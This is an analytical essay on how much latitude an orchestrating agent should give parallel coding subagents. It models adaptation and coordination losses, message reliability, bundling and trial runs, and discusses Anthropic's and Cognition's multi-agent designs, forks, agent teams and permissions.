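The first step is to list the decisions inside each subtask. Whoever writes the storage module will decide how to index the records, what to name the save function, whether to keep times in each shop's local time, and how many records to handle in a batch. If the brief is only "write the storage module", the subagent makes all of these decisions, including any the orchestrator didn't think of.

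The second step is to identify the decisions that other subtasks depend on. For each decision, ask which other subtasks' code would have to change if it came out differently. If none would, the copy should do whatever suits its module, and the remaining steps don't apply.

The third step is to estimate, for each decision that others depend on, how far conditions may depart from the brief. An orchestrator that has read the shops' files will have fewer surprises than one that has read only the specification. Comparing old briefs with the finished code also helps, because it shows how often their assumptions held.

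The fourth step is to estimate how much information is lost in messages. Delivery reports don't help much. In Claude Code's agent teams, which Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes, the software reports a message as sent once it writes the message to the recipient's mailbox file, whether or not the recipient uses it.

The last step is to choose whether to fix each decision in advance, make it centrally or leave it to the copy. The storage copy's work might include decisions of all three kinds.

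| Decision | Modules that depend on it | What the copy may discover | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to index records internally | None | Which searches are slow | Local, full adaptation |
| Name and inputs of the save function | Import, cleaning | Very little | Fixed in the brief |
| Local or universal time | Search, reports, export | What the shops' records contain | Central, after reports |
| Records per batch | All five others | How large the records are | Local, limited changes |

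A single level of discretion for the whole copy would be wrong for some of these decisions. Having to ask about its index would waste time, while renaming the save function without asking could break two other modules.

The best time format and the best batch size both depend on facts that the copies have yet to discover. A copy can move a batch size part of the way towards its own ideal, but it can't do that with a time format. When a decision is either/or and other code breaks if copies choose differently, it is usually safer to fix the choice in advance or make it centrally.

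### Six modules, one copy each

The batch sizes fit the model of Dessein and Santos. Let φ = 3, β = 1 and σ² = 1. If a module's batch size misses its own ideal by one unit, the loss is 3. Each of the other five modules also contains code that has to fit that batch size, and adds a loss of 1 if its code is off by one unit. When every copy passes on a share r of any change, and each message gets through with probability p, the expected loss for the six modules is

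18(1 − r)² + 30(1 − p)r²

The first term is the adaptation loss and the second is the coordination loss. The table uses the best r for each arrangement, except where the arrangement determines r.

| Arrangement | Response share (r) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 0 | 18 |
| Full adaptation, no messages | 1 | 30 |
| Limited adaptation, no messages | 0.375 | 11.25 |
| Limited adaptation, messages with p = 0.8 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
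| Two copies with three modules each, no messages between them | 0.5 | 9 |

Messages reduce the loss by 6.75 compared with limited adaptation without messages, so they are worth sending only if the overhead adds no more than that to the loss. If all six copies tell each other what they found, they send 30 messages, and each can add at most 0.225. Giving three modules to each of two copies reduces the loss by 2.25, so it is worth doing only if the longer contexts and slower work add no more than 2.25.

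To apply these limits, we need losses and costs in the same unit. Tokens are convenient, and He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, propose them as a unit of account for agent systems in general. Suppose one unit of loss takes 20,000 tokens to repair. Messaging is then worthwhile if it uses fewer than 135,000 tokens in total, or 4,500 per message, including the tokens spent on reading and acting on it. Bundling may cost up to 45,000. (The repair figure is only for illustration.)

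Messages and bundling partly replace each other. Two copies that hold three modules each and exchange messages have a loss of 3, so bundling saves only 1.5 once messages are in place. But the two copies need just six messages to report on all their modules. Together these messages save 6, so each is worth sending if it adds at most 1 to the loss, compared with 0.225 without bundling. If each message adds a lot to the loss, it makes sense to bundle first.

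Full adaptation, in which each copy does whatever is best for its module, has a loss of 30(1 − p). This is less than the plan's loss of 18 only if p is more than 0.4, so when messages get through less often than that, it is better to hold all the copies to the plan. At p = 0.8 full adaptation has a loss of 6, only 1.5 more than the best response, so holding the copies back matters much less when messages are reliable.

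The orchestrator could also collect reports and set all six batch sizes itself. If the reports leave a fifth of the variance unknown and every copy follows the orchestrator's numbers, the loss is 3.6. Copies that exchange messages of the same quality do worse, with a loss of 4.5, because they don't know which of their messages got through. But if the other copies miss each of the orchestrator's decisions one time in five, the lowest loss it can achieve is 7.2.

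As in the two-unit case, the orchestrator does better still by sending out its numbers as a revised plan. If everyone has the revised plan and each copy then moves 0.375 of the way from its number to what it knows to be best, the loss is 2.25. But no copy can start building until the slowest one has reported, a delay the calculation leaves out.

### Which estimates matter

None of these inputs will be accurate, so it helps to know which errors would lead to a bad choice. The next table shows the effect of doubling or halving one parameter at a time. The last three columns show how much the loss falls when the copies get discretion instead of a fixed plan, when they also get messages with p = 0.8, and when two copies instead of six share the work without messages.

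| Change | Best r without messages | Value of discretion | Value of messages | Value of bundling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 2.25 |
| σ² = 2 | 0.38 | 13.50 | 13.50 | 4.50 |
| σ² = 0.5 | 0.38 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 1.13 |
| β = 2 | 0.23 | 4.15 | 6.65 | 1.85 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.55 | 9.82 | 5.61 | 2.18 |
| φ = 6 | 0.55 | 19.64 | 11.22 | 4.36 |
| φ = 1.5 | 0.23 | 2.08 | 3.32 | 0.92 |

An error in β affects how far the copies should move, and an error in volatility affects whether messages are worth sending, but each error has little effect on the other decision.

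The value of messages depends most on p. Messages reduce the loss by 2.25 if p is 0.4, by 4.05 if it is 0.6, and by 8.68 if it is 0.9. Overestimating p also does harm because it makes the copies move too far. Suppose the designer expects p = 0.8 and tells the copies to pass on three quarters of any change. If p is really below 0.4, the copies would do better with no messages and smaller changes.

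The number of dependent modules matters too, but the brief doesn't have to list them all. The next table shows the loss without messages when there are five dependents and each copy chooses the best r for the ones its brief mentions.

| Dependents mentioned | Response share (r) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 11.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 12.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 13.68 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 18.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 30.00 |

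If the brief lists two of the module's five dependents, discretion is still clearly better than the plan. If it lists only one, discretion has no advantage, and if it lists none, the loss under discretion is two thirds higher than under the plan. Adding one sentence to the brief about who uses the module may therefore help more than estimating β carefully.

### Estimating the inputs with trial runs

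The designer doesn't have to estimate φ, β and σ² separately. Two trial arrangements are enough to find the best response share without messages. In one, the copies build exactly to the plan, with an average loss of F. In the other, each does what suits its own module and hears nothing from the rest, with an average loss of A. Then

r = F / (F + A)

and the loss at that r should be FA/(F + A). In the example, F is 18 and A is 30, which gives 0.375 and 11.25 again. If full adaptation with messages has a loss of M, then p = 1 − M/A. If the orchestrator collects reports and decides everything, and the copies follow its decisions, dividing the loss by F gives the residual variance share of the reports.

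Another run, with limited adaptation, tests the model. If the loss is well above FA/(F + A), the copies may be acting erratically or not holding back as instructed. Reading the code helps to tell these two causes apart, because it shows how far each copy moved.

Ordinary mistakes and an incomplete measure of loss can both distort the estimates. Copies make ordinary mistakes under every arrangement, and counting these as coordination or adaptation losses makes F and A look more alike than they are. Having a single agent write the whole program gives a rough measure of such mistakes, though its longer context may cause additional ones. The measure of loss also has to include both coordination and adaptation losses. Tests that run the combined program reveal modules that don't fit together, but may miss a module that fits with the others and does its own job badly.

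Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes starting with about 20 test queries, because early changes had large effects, such as raising a success rate from 30% to 80%. In the six-module case, 20 jobs would reveal some differences but not others. If local conditions are normally distributed and each arrangement gets its own 20 jobs, the gap between the fixed plan and limited adaptation is about two and a half standard errors. The gap between six copies and two is only 1.2 standard errors, and it would take about 85 jobs per arrangement to show it as clearly. Far fewer are needed if both arrangements run the same jobs, because most of the variation comes from how surprising each job is.

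Where tests can't measure the result, a language model can grade it. Anthropic's team found that a single model call that returned a score from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail grade agreed best with human judgement. The formula for r works with such scores if the shortfall in the score is proportional to the true loss. To decide how much messaging is worthwhile, you still have to convert that shortfall into tokens or time.

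Trial runs can also do damage if the copies work on real systems. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure, starting with simulations. The first trials here could use a copy of the repository with old sales records.

### How the wrong latitude shows

Incompatible parts are a sign that subagents have too much latitude. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, Cognition, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two subagents build a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Each part might be fine in some game, but the final agent has to combine them.

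It is worth checking what each copy knew before reducing the copies' discretion. If one copy announced its change and another ignored the message, p is too low. If the copy that made the change was never told that another module used its output, the simplest remedy is to include that in its brief.

A copy with too little latitude can follow its brief faithfully and still produce useless work. For example, a copy told to store 100 records per batch does so even though each record turns out to contain a large image, and the program runs out of memory. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that when Cognition let one Devin agent manage others, the managers tended to give overly prescriptive instructions, which backfired when they didn't know the codebase well. In terms of the model, the managers fixed decisions that depended on conditions they hadn't seen.

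If several copies ask the same question, the brief is missing something, and correcting it takes less work than answering each copy separately. Copies that can't ask have to guess, so the gap shows up in their work instead. Anthropic's research system at first gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains.

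Subagents can produce parts that fit together but are all wrong in the same way. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models can be vulnerable to the same inputs. If six copies misread an ambiguous sentence identically, their modules will pass every test of whether they work together. Giving the copies more or less latitude won't help, but comparing the result with the user's original request may reveal the mistake.

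### What developers recommend

Yan's article and Anthropic's account of its research system appeared one day apart in June 2025 and seem to conflict. Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on its internal research tests. Yan advised developers to default to one agent that does everything in sequence, and to compress its history if the context gets too long.

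Anthropic and Yan had different tasks in mind. One of Anthropic's examples was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. What one subagent finds out about a company's board doesn't affect how another should research the next. Yan was writing about agents that build things, where every action involves choices that other parts have to match. He argued that sending each subagent the original request isn't enough, because the subagents still can't see what the others are doing, so the bird and the background may end up in different visual styles.

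In the model's six-module case, a single agent that writes everything has no adaptation or coordination loss, so using one instead of six silent copies reduces the loss by up to 11.25. If β is only 0.05, as it might be for separate searches, the reduction is at most about 1.4, which is a weak reason to give up parallel work.

Anthropic also wrote that multi-agent systems were poorly suited to tasks with many dependencies between agents, and that most coding offered fewer truly parallel tasks than research. Its 90.2% gain does not measure how well copies work together, because the lead agent was Claude Opus 4 and the subagents were the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from dividing the work rather than from using more tokens. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with four times for a single agent, and on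 a separate browsing test the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance.

Even when subagents search independently, the work must be divided in advance so that they don't gather the same information. Anthropic did this by giving each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. All of this had to be in the brief because the lead agent couldn't steer its subagents once they had started, and they couldn't coordinate with each other.

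By April 2026, Yan had accepted a narrower class of multi-agent systems, in which only one agent writes and the others advise or review. He reported that reviewers worked best when they shared no context with the agent that wrote the code. Cognition's reviewer found an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submitted. A reviewer doesn't have to match its work to anyone else's, so it loses little by lacking the writer's context, and it may find more problems.

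### Forks and teams

Coding tools now offer several ways to share information among copies. In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent starts with a task message and some standing project files, while a *fork* starts with the whole conversation so far. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends forks when any other subagent would need too much background. Forks can be cheaper for such tasks because they reuse text the system has already processed for the parent. *Fork Subagent Design* describes a similar feature in Qwen's coding agent.

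A fork largely solves the problem of a poor brief, but it can't include what the other copies find later. If the storage copy discovers large records ten minutes after six forks have started, the other five won't have that information, just as ordinary subagents wouldn't. Forking follows Yan's advice to share full context, but it doesn't solve his other problem of parallel agents making conflicting choices.

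Agent teams let copies pass on later discoveries by messaging each other directly, and members can also share a task list. Anthropic still labels the feature experimental and leaves it off by default. It suggests teams for new modules that each have a different owner, or for changes that span several layers of a program. It recommends a single session or ordinary subagents for edits to the same file or work with many dependencies.

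In the model, messaging helps more when dependencies are moderate than when they are strongest, which fits the recommendation not to use it in the strongest case. With p = 0.8, messages among the six copies reduce the loss by 1.1 when β is 0.05, by 6.75 when it is 1, and by 3.1 when it is 10. When dependencies are very strong, the copies should stay so close to the plan that they have little to report, unless a single agent takes over all the modules.

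The companies still disagree about moderately connected writing tasks. Anthropic offers teams for some of them, while Yan considers free negotiation among many agents mostly a distraction. He prefers a manager that divides the work among other agents and combines the results. At first, Cognition's managers acted as if the agents under them shared their information, and those agents didn't pass on discoveries unless developers had worked on getting them to. Neither company has published a comparison of the two approaches on the same coupled coding tasks, so designers have to measure p for each system.

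Anthropic also advises starting with three to five team members and giving each five or six tasks. It gives no measurements to support these numbers, but using a few members with several tasks each is consistent with the calculation above, in which bundling made messages fewer and more valuable. A team of six copies with one module each would exceed the recommended starting size.

Separate working copies of the code, called *worktrees*, stop parallel sessions from overwriting each other's work, and Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* recommends them for tasks that touch the same files. But worktrees don't make the sessions' decisions compatible. Two subagent copies in separate worktrees can still give the same function different names, and the clash will appear when someone combines their changes. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* accordingly starts with dependencies,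 and treats three or more independent pieces of work as a strong signal to delegate.

### Permissions are a separate question

Limits on what a copy may do are different from limits on its latitude, though the two can look alike. In Claude Code, a developer can deny a subagent the tools for editing files or make its commands wait for the user's approval. These limits concern which actions the user has authorized and how much harm a mistake or an attack could do. The loss calculation treats every available action as acceptable and compares them only by how well they fit.

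A copy can need wide discretion but few permissions, or the reverse. A security reviewer may need complete freedom to decide what to investigate, but no right to change a file. The copy that writes the storage module needs to change files, but should have no choice about the name of the save function. A low expected loss also doesn't justify letting a copy delete the shops' original records, because the formula doesn't include the harm to their owners.

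Permissions should therefore be set first, and the choice between fixed, central and local decisions should apply only to the remaining actions. Permission checks and central decisions are also easy to confuse. When a member of a Claude Code agent team starts in planning mode, the software approves its plan on arrival, without the lead reviewing it. This can look like a central decision because the member has to submit the plan to the lead before it can edit anything. The usual permission checks still apply to each later edit and command, but nobody has checked whether the plan fits the other modules.
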